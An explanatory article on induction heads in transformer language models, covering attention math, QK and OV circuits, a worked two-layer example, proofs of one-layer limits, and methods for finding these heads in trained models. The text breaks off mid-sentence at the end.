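# Induction heads in transformers, and how splitting token representations shows what their attention responds to

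## What must one know about attention to follow an induction head?

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head attends back to B and raises the probability of B as the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described and named these heads in a study of very small language models at the AI company Anthropic. The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained neural network.

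The models are transformers, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer uses attention to move information from one place in a text to another, and an attention head is a single unit that does this.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models of Elhage and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The cuts can look arbitrary. In these models, the name "Ralph" with a space in front of it is one token, but at the start of a paragraph, where no space comes before it, it is split into "R" and "alph". If a text contains "R" followed by "alph", and "R" appears again some lines later, an induction head helps the model predict that "alph" comes next.

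The model stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token embedding, and learns its values in training. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, this vector had 512 numbers. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, and the attention formula compares vectors without regard to how far apart the tokens are, so the model needs another source of information about order. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each token embedding, the position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. They built it from sine and cosine waves of different lengths so that the vector for a position $k$ steps later would be a fixed linear function of the vector for the current position. This should make it easy for a head to learn to attend to, say, the previous token. Learned position embeddings gave nearly identical results.

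The sum of the two embeddings is the first hidden state at that position, a hidden state being the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer then computes something and adds the result to the hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the bookkeeping for a modern model; with $e_i$ for the token embedding at position $i$ and $p_i$ for the position embedding, the hidden state that any layer receives is

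$$x_i = e_i + p_i + \sum_{\text{earlier heads } h} o_i^{h} + \sum_{\text{earlier feed-forward layers } m} f_i^{m}$$

Here $o_i^h$ is the output of head $h$ at position $i$, and $f_i^m$ is the output of a feed-forward layer, a small non-linear network that works on each position separately. This running sum is called the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Components never overwrite the stream, but a later one can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative.

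Many papers call the hidden state at every layer an "embedding". Elhage and colleagues think the word is misleading, because the hidden state at one position often carries information about other tokens. After one layer, the hidden state at "alph" may include the information that "R" came before it, and induction depends on this kind of information. It is safer to use "embedding" only for the input vectors.

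### One head in formulas

Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer, each with a head dimension $d_h$ of 64. A head owns four learned matrices, and it begins by using three of them to turn each hidden state into three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The query belongs to the position $i$ that receives information, and the keys and values belong to the positions $j$ that may supply it. In the induction example the second "R" provides the query, and the earlier "alph" provides a key and a value. For every pair of positions the head computes an attention score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of the head dimension:

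$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$. With 64 dimensions, a typical product therefore has a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by 8 reduces it to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large products would make the gradients, which the network learns from, extremely small.

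A language model that predicts the next token must not see it in advance. The causal mask takes care of this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. The softmax function then turns each query's row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so masked positions get no weight. The table of weights $a_{ij}$ is the attention pattern. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and uses its fourth matrix to write the result back to the stream:

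$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

Vaswani and colleagues described this last step differently, as laying the results of all the heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two descriptions are equivalent, since one can cut the large matrix into a block for each head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add up the products. This is why we can speak of what a single head writes.

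After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at each position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into the model's probabilities for the next token.

The next-token loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts all the matrices to lower the average loss over a large body of text.

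### Scores and patterns

The score and the pattern are different quantities but easy to confuse, as a small example shows. In a head with dimension 4, the query (2, 0, 1, 1) has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys (1, 0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0). Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first row of the table shows the resulting pattern.

| Case | Scores | Pattern |
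|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 2 added to every score | 4, 3, 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 3 added to the third score only | 2, 1, 3 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 |
| Every score doubled | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |

In the third case, the first key's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.245 although its score has not changed. The score depends only on the query and that key, but the weights in a row must sum to 1, so each weight depends on every score in the row.

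Adding a constant $c$ to every score in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor $e^c$, which cancels. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that the differences between scores determine the attention completely. In the example, the first key gets $e^{2-1} \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the second, and the ratio would be the same if the scores were 102 and 101. Doubling the scores, however, also doubles the differences and makes the pattern sharper.

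For this reason, a whole parameter can have no effect on the attention pattern. Many transformers add a learned constant vector, called a bias, to all queries and another to all keys. Suppose the key bias in the example is (1, 1, 1, 1). Its dot product with the query is 4, so the score of each of the three keys rises by 2, as in the second row of the table. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) gives the general argument. Multiplying out (query + query bias) · (key + key bias) produces four terms. The two that contain the key bias are the same for every key in the row, so softmax cancels them. The query bias still affects the pattern, because its product with the key varies from key to key and so favors some keys whatever the query is. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) reaches the same result and calls the key bias redundant.

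Softmax treats each query separately, so the constant may differ from one row to the next. Adding a constant down a column, to one key's score under every query, does change the pattern. This makes raw scores hard to compare, since a score of 4 can go with most of the weight in one row and almost none in another. Any part of a score that depends only on the query, however large, has no effect on where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues noted that the weights that govern attention are not comparable between queries, and they saw no clearly right way to normalise them.

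### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices always act in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \, W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T} \, x_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

so only the product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$ matters for where the head attends. This is the QK circuit. In the same way a position that receives weight $a_{ij}$ contributes $a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the output, and the product $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, fixes what the head writes once it attends somewhere.

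Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the QK and OV circuits separately. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern instead of computing a new one. The weights $a_{ij}$ are now fixed, and each head's output is a weighted sum of values, so doubling the values doubles the output. All of a head's non-linearity is in the softmax, on the QK side.

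The separation also affects what a model predicts. What a head copies from a position depends only on that position; the receiving position affects only how much weight the copied information gets. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose one head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logit of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". The OV circuit receives the same hidden state for "keep" in both cases, so the head must also raise the logits for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in one-layer models.

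### The two-layer attention-only transformer

Much of the research on induction heads uses a simplified model with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues' models typically had 12 heads per layer, a head dimension of 64 and hidden states of 768 numbers, and could process 2,048 tokens at a time. Researchers usually name a head by its layer and number, both counted from zero, so L0H3 is the fourth head of the first layer.

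One advantage of a two-layer attention-only model is that, with the attention patterns frozen, the remaining operations are linear, so one can expand the logits into a sum over paths from the input to the output. A path can go straight from the embedding to the unembedding, pass through one head, or pass through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. With 12 heads in each layer, that makes 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. Feed-forward layers would prevent this expansion because they apply a non-linear function to the hidden state.

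Two is also the smallest number of attention layers that lets one head use another head's output. A model with no attention layers can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. One layer adds rules such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier "keep" and the current "in" together make "mind" more likely, but its heads still compute their scores from the raw embeddings. In the second layer, the queries and keys come from hidden states that the first-layer heads have altered. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

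Theoretical accounts often leave out layer normalisation too. Before a layer uses a hidden state, this operation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues left it out of their equations, although the models they trained included it. They argue that the omission is mostly harmless because every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division is harder to handle because the divisor varies from one hidden state to the next. On the query side, it rescales a whole row of scores, as in the last line of the table above, and on the key side it can change which key scores highest.

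Their models also handle position in an unusual way. They add sine-wave position vectors only when computing queries and keys, so no position embedding enters the residual stream and the running sum has no $p_i$ term. Results from such models may not transfer to models that put position in the stream.

Attention-only models also do not represent full transformers in general, because they lack feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on those layers a major weakness of their work.

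### What a picture of attention leaves out

Researchers often draw an attention pattern as a grid, with a row for each query, a column for each key, and a darker cell for a larger weight. On a repeated passage, an induction head produces a distinctive line parallel to the diagonal. The grid is useful, and some of its faults are easy to fix. For example, when an induction head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token of the text. The grid shows a dark cell there, even though the head moves almost no information because the first token's value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector, so that the grid shows how much information moves.

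No such correction explains why the head attends where it does. The grid labels its rows and columns with tokens, but the head computes its scores from hidden states, which can contain a lot of information that the tokens do not reveal. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a clear case in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". The later head seems to respond when a country does not fit its surroundings. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. With the other African countries, the weight was mostly higher than that, but the median was only 0.27, so the mismatch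 is probably just part of the explanation.

Freezing the attention patterns does not help here, because it takes as given the patterns we want to explain. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) criticize their own group's earlier method for this. With that method, researchers could tell that a model said "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally", but not why it had attended there. An update in Anthropic's research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, called the formation of attention patterns the core remaining problem in understanding attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also starts from the observation that researchers lack tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token.

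Both hidden states that enter an attention score are sums, so one can multiply out the product and see how much each pair of parts contributes to the score. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) does this with token embeddings, position embeddings and the outputs of first-layer heads.

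## How do two attention layers carry out induction?

Researchers write the rule of induction as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. A may have occurred several times before, so an exact definition has to pick one occurrence. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the correct output at each position as the token right after the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank symbol if there is no earlier copy. In the string "baebcabebdea", from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the final "a" has two earlier copies. An "e" follows the first and a "b" follows the second, so the answer is "b".

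The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with a memorised table of word statistics. Unlike the table, the rule also works for a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training, as long as the text repeats itself.

A head at the second A has to attend to B, but the hidden state at B initially contains no information about A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason induction takes two layers, one to put information about A at B's position and the next to use that information to find B.

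B's position has to record which token came before it. The first A's position cannot record that B came next, because the causal mask stops it from receiving anything from later positions, so attending to the first A would not tell the second A which token followed. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point in terms of pairs of heads: information about a token can travel only through positions at or after that token.

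### A worked example

Consider the sequence BOS A B C A, where BOS is a special token that marks the beginning of the text. The vocabulary has four tokens, so a "one-hot" vector of four numbers, with a single 1 and three 0s, can represent each token. In the order BOS, A, B, C, the vector for B is (0, 0, 1, 0). Each hidden state in this example has eight numbers, four in a token slot and four in a previous-token slot. The embedding puts the token's vector in the token slot and zeros in the other, so the hidden state at B starts as (0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0).

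The first layer has one head, a previous-token head. Its scores depend only on position, and the score for the preceding position is so much higher than the others that we can treat the attention weight there as 1. Its OV circuit copies the contents of the attended position's token slot into the current position's previous-token slot. At B, the head attends to A and adds (0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0). The hidden state is now (0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0), which encodes that the current token is B and the previous one was A.

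The second layer also has one head, the induction head. Its query matrix reads only the token slot and its key matrix reads only the previous-token slot. Write $t_i$ for the token slot at the query position and $u_j$ for the previous-token slot at the key position. If the query matrix also multiplies by 10, the score in a head of dimension 4 is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{10\,(t_i \cdot u_j)}{\sqrt{4}} = 5\,(t_i \cdot u_j)$$

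The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. A match is therefore worth 5, and anything else is worth 0. For the query at the last A, the scores are:

| Position | Token slot | Previous-token slot | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | BOS | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | BOS | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

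The attention weight on B is $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 0.97. The induction head's OV circuit then reads the token slot at B, and the unembedding turns the head's output into a higher logit for B. The stronger the OV circuit, the more B's probability rises. If the head is the only source of logits, B's probability is 0.47 when the head adds 1 to a token's logit per unit of attention, and 0.98 when it adds 5.

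Olsson and colleagues call the two halves of this behaviour prefix matching and copying. In prefix matching, the QK circuit makes the head attend to a token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. In copying, the OV circuit raises the logit of the attended token.

Only the induction head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token. The previous-token head does the same thing at every position, whether or not the text ever repeats, and in the worked example it has already processed B before the second A appears. It is easy to credit the previous-token head with the search, as *Induction*, a tutorial by Demidov and Goswami (2024), does when it describes that head looking back for an earlier "cat" and recalling that "sat" followed.

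### Why the sequence starts with BOS

The first position can attend only to itself, so the previous-token head copies the first token into that position's previous-token slot. If the sequence starts with BOS, this makes it look as if BOS follows another BOS, which is harmless because BOS never occurs again.

Without BOS, the sequence is A B C A, and the first A carries the label "the token before was A". The query at the last A now matches two keys, those at the first A and at B, and gives each a weight of $e^5/(2e^5+2)$, just under 0.50. The head raises A as much as B, although A never followed A in the text.

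*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, handles the same problem by checking whether a position is the first and, if so, returning a vector of zeros as the previous token. A start token makes this check unnecessary.

BOS also gives the head a place to attend when it has nothing to copy. C has no earlier copy, so every score there is 0, and the head spreads its attention evenly over four positions and writes a meaningless mixture of their values. Trained heads avoid this by putting most of their attention on the first token. The example behaves the same way if the key at BOS scores 2.5 under every query, which a query bias can produce, and the value at BOS is zero. The head at C then puts 0.80 of its weight on BOS and writes little, while the head at the last A still gives B a weight of 0.91.

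### Where the example is too neat

A match worth 5 is enough for five positions but not for a long text. Over 2,048 positions, its weight is only $e^5/(e^5+2047)$, about 0.07, because the small contributions from the other positions add up. Getting back to 0.97 takes a match worth about 11. *The Transformer Cookbook* shows that if the best of $n$ scores leads the rest by $\gamma$, the softmax weights differ from perfect one-position attention by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total. To keep attention equally focused as the text gets longer, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

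Softmax also doesn't select only the latest occurrence, as the convention requires. In "baebcabebdea" with BOS in front, the example head gives a weight of 0.48 each to the "e" and the "b" that followed earlier copies of "a". It averages over both, whereas the definition by Sanford and colleagues uses only the "b". A small bonus for later positions breaks the tie, and *The Transformer Cookbook* describes several ways to add one.

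Real previous-token heads are also less exact. The one Elhage and colleagues examined attended mostly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two back. If the head in the example put 0.8 of its weight on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one, the match at B would score 4, and both As would score 1 because the head would partly label each of them with its own token. B would still get a weight of 0.88, so the circuit can tolerate a fair amount of this imprecision.

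Finally, no model has a separate dimension for each token in its vocabulary. One-hot vectors for 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 dimensions per slot, and the models Elhage and colleagues studied had hidden states with only 768 in total. But matching only requires vectors whose dot products are large for the same token and small for different ones. *The Transformer Cookbook* shows that random vectors with $m$ entries of plus or minus $1/\sqrt{m}$ are likely to have small dot products with one another, and that the dimension $m$ needed to keep them small grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Each slot then becomes a set of directions in the residual stream, and a head reads it with a matrix that responds to those directions and not to others.

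### Three kinds of composition

The induction head works because one of its matrices reads what the previous-token head wrote. A second-layer head has three matrices that read from the residual stream, and Demidov and Goswami define a kind of composition for each. In Q-composition, the query matrix reads an earlier head's output, so the output affects what the later head looks for. In K-composition, the key matrix reads it, so the output affects which positions the later head finds. In V-composition, the value matrix reads it, so the output affects what information the later head moves.

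The worked example uses K-composition. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and suppose the previous-token head attends only to the position before. Its output at position $j$ is then $e_{j-1}W_{OV}^{(0)}$, where the superscript gives the layer. When the second layer's key matrix reads this output and its query matrix reads the plain embedding, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i \, W_{QK}^{(1)} \, \big(W_{OV}^{(0)}\big)^{\mathsf T} \, e_{j-1}^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

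Because of the subscript $j-1$, the head compares the current token with the token before each candidate, but attends to the candidate itself. For this to be induction, the product of the middle matrices must give a high score when the two tokens are the same, whatever they are. Elhage and colleagues call this the minimal way to build an induction head, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives K-composition as the typical arrangement.

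With V-composition, the value matrix would read the previous-token slot, so the head would attend to B but copy A, which is the wrong token. In general, V-composition makes two heads act as a single head, whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of theirs. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers form a virtual head that copies information from the token two positions back. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head, because they change attention scores, which then pass through a softmax.

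An induction head can use Q- and K-composition together to match more than one token. In BOS X A B Y A C X A, the last A has two earlier copies, one followed by B and the other by C. A head that matches a single token splits its attention between B and C. But the last A comes after X, as does the A before B. If another first-layer head writes the token from two positions back into a separate slot, the induction head's query can include both the current token, A, and the previous one, X, and the key at each position can include the two tokens before it. With 5 points per matching token, B scores 10 and C scores 5, so B gets an attention weight of 0.99.

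*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends this to $k$ tokens, with $k$ first-layer heads that each copy from a fixed distance and one second-layer head that compares the contexts. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) likewise proves that two layers can represent induction when the next token depends on any fixed number of earlier ones. Trained models may do something similar. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer model and originally found significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. After they found a bug in their software, the corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

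### Moving positions instead of tokens

A different design uses only Q-composition and stores no information about the previous token at B. In BOS A B C A, a first-layer head at the last A attends to the earlier A because the tokens are the same. It copies the earlier A's position vector, since copying the identical token would be pointless, and the hidden state at the last A now includes "position 1". In the second layer, the query matrix turns "position 1" into "position 2", and the keys are the position vectors. The head therefore attends to position 2, where B is, and copies B. A query matrix can make this shift with sine-wave position vectors because moving one position forward is a fixed linear function of them. Elhage and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic, because positions are used like addresses in a computer's memory.

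The last A also matches itself, so the first-layer head copies "position 4" as well as "position 1", and the query points to position 5 as well as position 2. The mask hides position 5 because it is in the future, so the self-match weakens the query but doesn't send it to a wrong token.

This design needs position vectors in the residual stream. The OV circuit can copy only what the hidden state contains, and the models of Elhage and colleagues keep position out of the hidden state. A first-layer head in such a model could find the earlier A but could copy only the fact that it is an A. The same is true with rotary encoding, a popular method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but leaves the values unchanged.

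A deeper model could get around this by computing the position. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier positions gives each one a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$, so the model can recover $i$ from that weight. Constructions in *The Transformer Cookbook* rely on this. But the model would need one layer to compute the position, another to copy it and a third to use it, so the pointer design is impossible in a two-layer model of this kind.

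### What one layer can do

In a model with a single attention layer, a head has no earlier head to compose with. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as the sum of a table of token pairs and many skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram "A … B C", the presence of A somewhere earlier changes the probability that C follows the current token B. One example is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", since Israel's parliament is the Knesset. A head stores such patterns in two separate tables. Its QK circuit determines how much B attends to A, and its OV circuit determines how much attending to A changes the probability of C, so the effect is roughly a product $f_1(A,B)\,f_2(A,C)$. Neither factor depends on all three tokens, which is why one-layer models make errors such as "keep … in bay".

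One-layer models nevertheless use these tables for a crude kind of repetition. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the model of Elhage and colleagues were mainly copying, which means they attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised the probability of those tokens. A head may even imitate induction by attending from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicting "alph". But the head learns which tokens are plausible from the training data. It can repeat "alph" after "R" because it has learned that the two go together, but it can't do the same for two tokens that it has never seen side by side.

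The right prediction is B after BOS A B C A and C after BOS B A C A. Both sequences contain the same tokens and end in A, so the heads of a one-layer model with no position information average the same values with the same weights in both cases. The model must therefore make the same prediction for both and be wrong at least once.

If repeats always come at the same distance, a head can rely on position alone and attend to a fixed offset, but a general solution has to work at any distance. In the smallest case, which Xu and colleagues mention, a model trained only on A B A → B can get a low loss by copying the token before the final A, but it then fails on A B C A.

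### The limit on one-layer models

Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can do this only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the input. If it has $h$ heads and embedding dimension $m$, uses $p$ bits of precision per number, and solves the induction task on every input of length $n$, then

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

The symbol $\Omega(n)$ means "at least some constant times $n$". The bound holds even with an alphabet of three symbols.

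The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then state the bit $f_{i^*}$. Since Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, her message must distinguish all $2^k$ possible strings, which takes at least $k$ bits.

Now they build an input of length $n = 2k+1$ for the transformer:

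$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, \texttt{?}$$

Bob sets every symbol $e_i$ to 0 except $e_{i^*}$, which he sets to a question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the input is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. Exactly one question mark appears before the final one, and the symbol right after that earlier question mark is the bit Bob wants. A transformer that solves the induction task must output that bit at the last position.

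Bob needs only a short message from Alice to compute this output. The last query is always the same because the last position always holds a question mark. In a one-layer model, the key and value at each of Alice's positions depend only on her bit there and the position itself, so she can compute her share of the softmax in advance. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of the sum of her exponentials. Bob adds his own share and finishes the calculation. Alice's message has on the order of $hmp$ bits, and it must have at least $k = (n-1)/2$.

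This argument fails with a second layer, because a previous-token head in the first layer may have written Bob's symbol $e_i$ into the hidden state at $f_i$. Alice then cannot compute her keys without knowing what Bob chose.

The theorem allows the query, key and value to be any functions of the position and the input vector, so the bound holds for every position encoding. It also allows any function to turn the final vector into an output, so adding a feed-forward layer of any size after the attention layer does not help. By contrast, a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and a precision that grows only with $\log n$, provided the alphabet is no larger than $n$. Sanford and colleagues credit one such construction, with a single head in each layer, to Bietti and colleagues (2023).

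The bound is less restrictive for models of practical size. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits per number has $hmp = 147{,}456$, and Elhage and colleagues' models process only 2,048 tokens at a time. The theorem shows that no one-layer model of fixed size can handle inputs of every length, but it does not rule out a one-layer solution at this size. The practical evidence against one layer comes from training. Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models, and Bietti and colleagues found it hard to train such models on the task.

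### An exception: mixing neighbouring tokens

The theorem assumes that each key depends on a single token, but a small change to the attention formula removes this assumption. Olsson and colleagues were the first to try it, mixing each key with the previous position's key in a proportion that each head learned. They called the result "smeared keys". They reasoned that a standard transformer needs two layers only because the key has to reflect both the attended token and the one before it. With smeared keys, even one-layer models developed the improvement in prediction over long contexts that the group attributes to induction heads.

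Xu and colleagues do the same for the values:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

This method, KV shifting attention, adds only four learned numbers per head. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$ gives each position the key of the previous token and the value of its own token. In A B C A, the position of B then has A's key and B's value, so the last A attends to B and copies it in a single step. BOS is no longer needed to prevent a false match, because the formula uses a zero vector in place of the first position's missing predecessor.

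Xu and colleagues prove that one KV shifting layer with one head can represent their formal version of induction exactly. The standard two-layer construction they compare it with only approximates the same function and needs hidden states twice as wide. The extra width corresponds to the second slot in the worked example, which a standard model needs to store the previous token in the residual stream between the layers. KV shifting doesn't need this slot because it uses the previous token immediately.

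To test this, Xu and colleagues trained small models on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which each repeated token was followed by the same token as before. The models used the design of Meta's Llama language models, including the feed-forward layers. A one-layer standard transformer had great difficulty learning the task. A two-layer standard transformer and a one-layer model with KV shifting both learned it perfectly, but the model with KV shifting learned much faster. Giving the standard model four layers did not make it learn faster. When the researchers cut the hidden state from 1,024 numbers to 8, the two-layer standard model did very badly, which fits the argument about width.

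## How is the circuit found and tested in a trained model?

Induction heads aren't labeled in a trained model's weights, so researchers usually look first at where each head attends on a repeated sequence, then at what it outputs. Finally, they alter the model's internal computation to see whether its predictions depend on the head as the theory implies.

### The induction score

The standard test uses a sequence of $N$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of the sequence. For position $i$ in the second copy, the earlier occurrence of the same token is at $i-N$, and the token after it is at $i-N+1$. This is where an induction head should attend. The induction score is a head's average attention weight on that position. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, average over every position in the second copy except the last:

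$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Repeating five tokens gives the sequence A B C D E A B C D E. The second B is at position 7, counting from 1, so the head should attend to position 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, which holds C. A perfect induction head scores 1. Bajaj and colleagues repeat 1,000 tokens, and a head that spread its attention evenly would then score about 0.0007.

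Random tokens prevent a head from relying on what it has learned about which words go together. In ordinary text, a model may predict "sky" after "blue" even if the pair hasn't appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues considered random tokens probably the hardest test for an induction head. They drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The heads they had identified as induction heads still attended to the right places, although the model had never trained on text like this.

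The right position is always exactly $N-1$ places back, so a head that always attended that far back would score 1 without comparing any tokens. Running the test with several values of $N$ rules this out.

A high score also doesn't show how much context the head matches. If each token occurs only once in the first copy, a head that matches one token and a head that matches three will attend to the same place. Their attention differs only when the current token has appeared several times before, followed by different tokens. Saanum (2025) found that induction heads do use context to predict the next token.

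The test also omits inexact repeats. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings, and describes the two as working in parallel. Disabling the token-copying heads in the language model Llama-2-7b made it paraphrase text that it would otherwise have copied word for word, such as by writing "times" instead of "cases". A test built from exact repeats of random tokens is poorly suited to finding the meaning-copying heads that made this paraphrasing possible.

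Finally, the score measures only attention. A head could attend to B every time and still have no effect on B's logit, or even lower it.

### Does the head copy what it attends to?

To see what a head writes, one can extend its OV circuit to the vocabulary at both ends. Let $W_E$ be the table of token embeddings, with one row per token, and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The expanded OV matrix is

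$$M = W_E \, W_{OV} \, W_U$$

The entry in row $t$ and column $u$ of $M$ gives the change in token $u$'s logit when the head puts all its attention on token $t$. In a copying head, the diagonal entries should be large and positive. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted combination of tokens $v$ for which $vM = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. A typical eigenvector has positive and negative entries, for example positive for singular words and negative for plural ones. Attending to words in either group then raises the logits of that group and lowers those of the other. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and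 many complex ones, so a head is unlikely to have nearly all positive eigenvalues by chance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were mainly copying.

Positive eigenvalues still don't prove that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive. Attending to the first token raises that token's own logit by 4, but attending to the second token lowers its own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so we can conclude from positive eigenvalues only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

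Elhage and colleagues also tried more direct measures, such as the diagonal itself and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These also indicated copying, but they did not think any measure fully captured it. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that seemed to copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense but not of tokens.

The same test works for matching. The attention score in a K-composition circuit contains a product of the induction head's QK matrix and the previous-token head's OV matrix. Extended to the vocabulary, this product should give a high score when the two tokens are the same, so its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. When Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive its QK and OV eigenvalues were, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive.

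This might look circular, since the researchers had picked out these heads by their strong K-composition. They had measured its strength as

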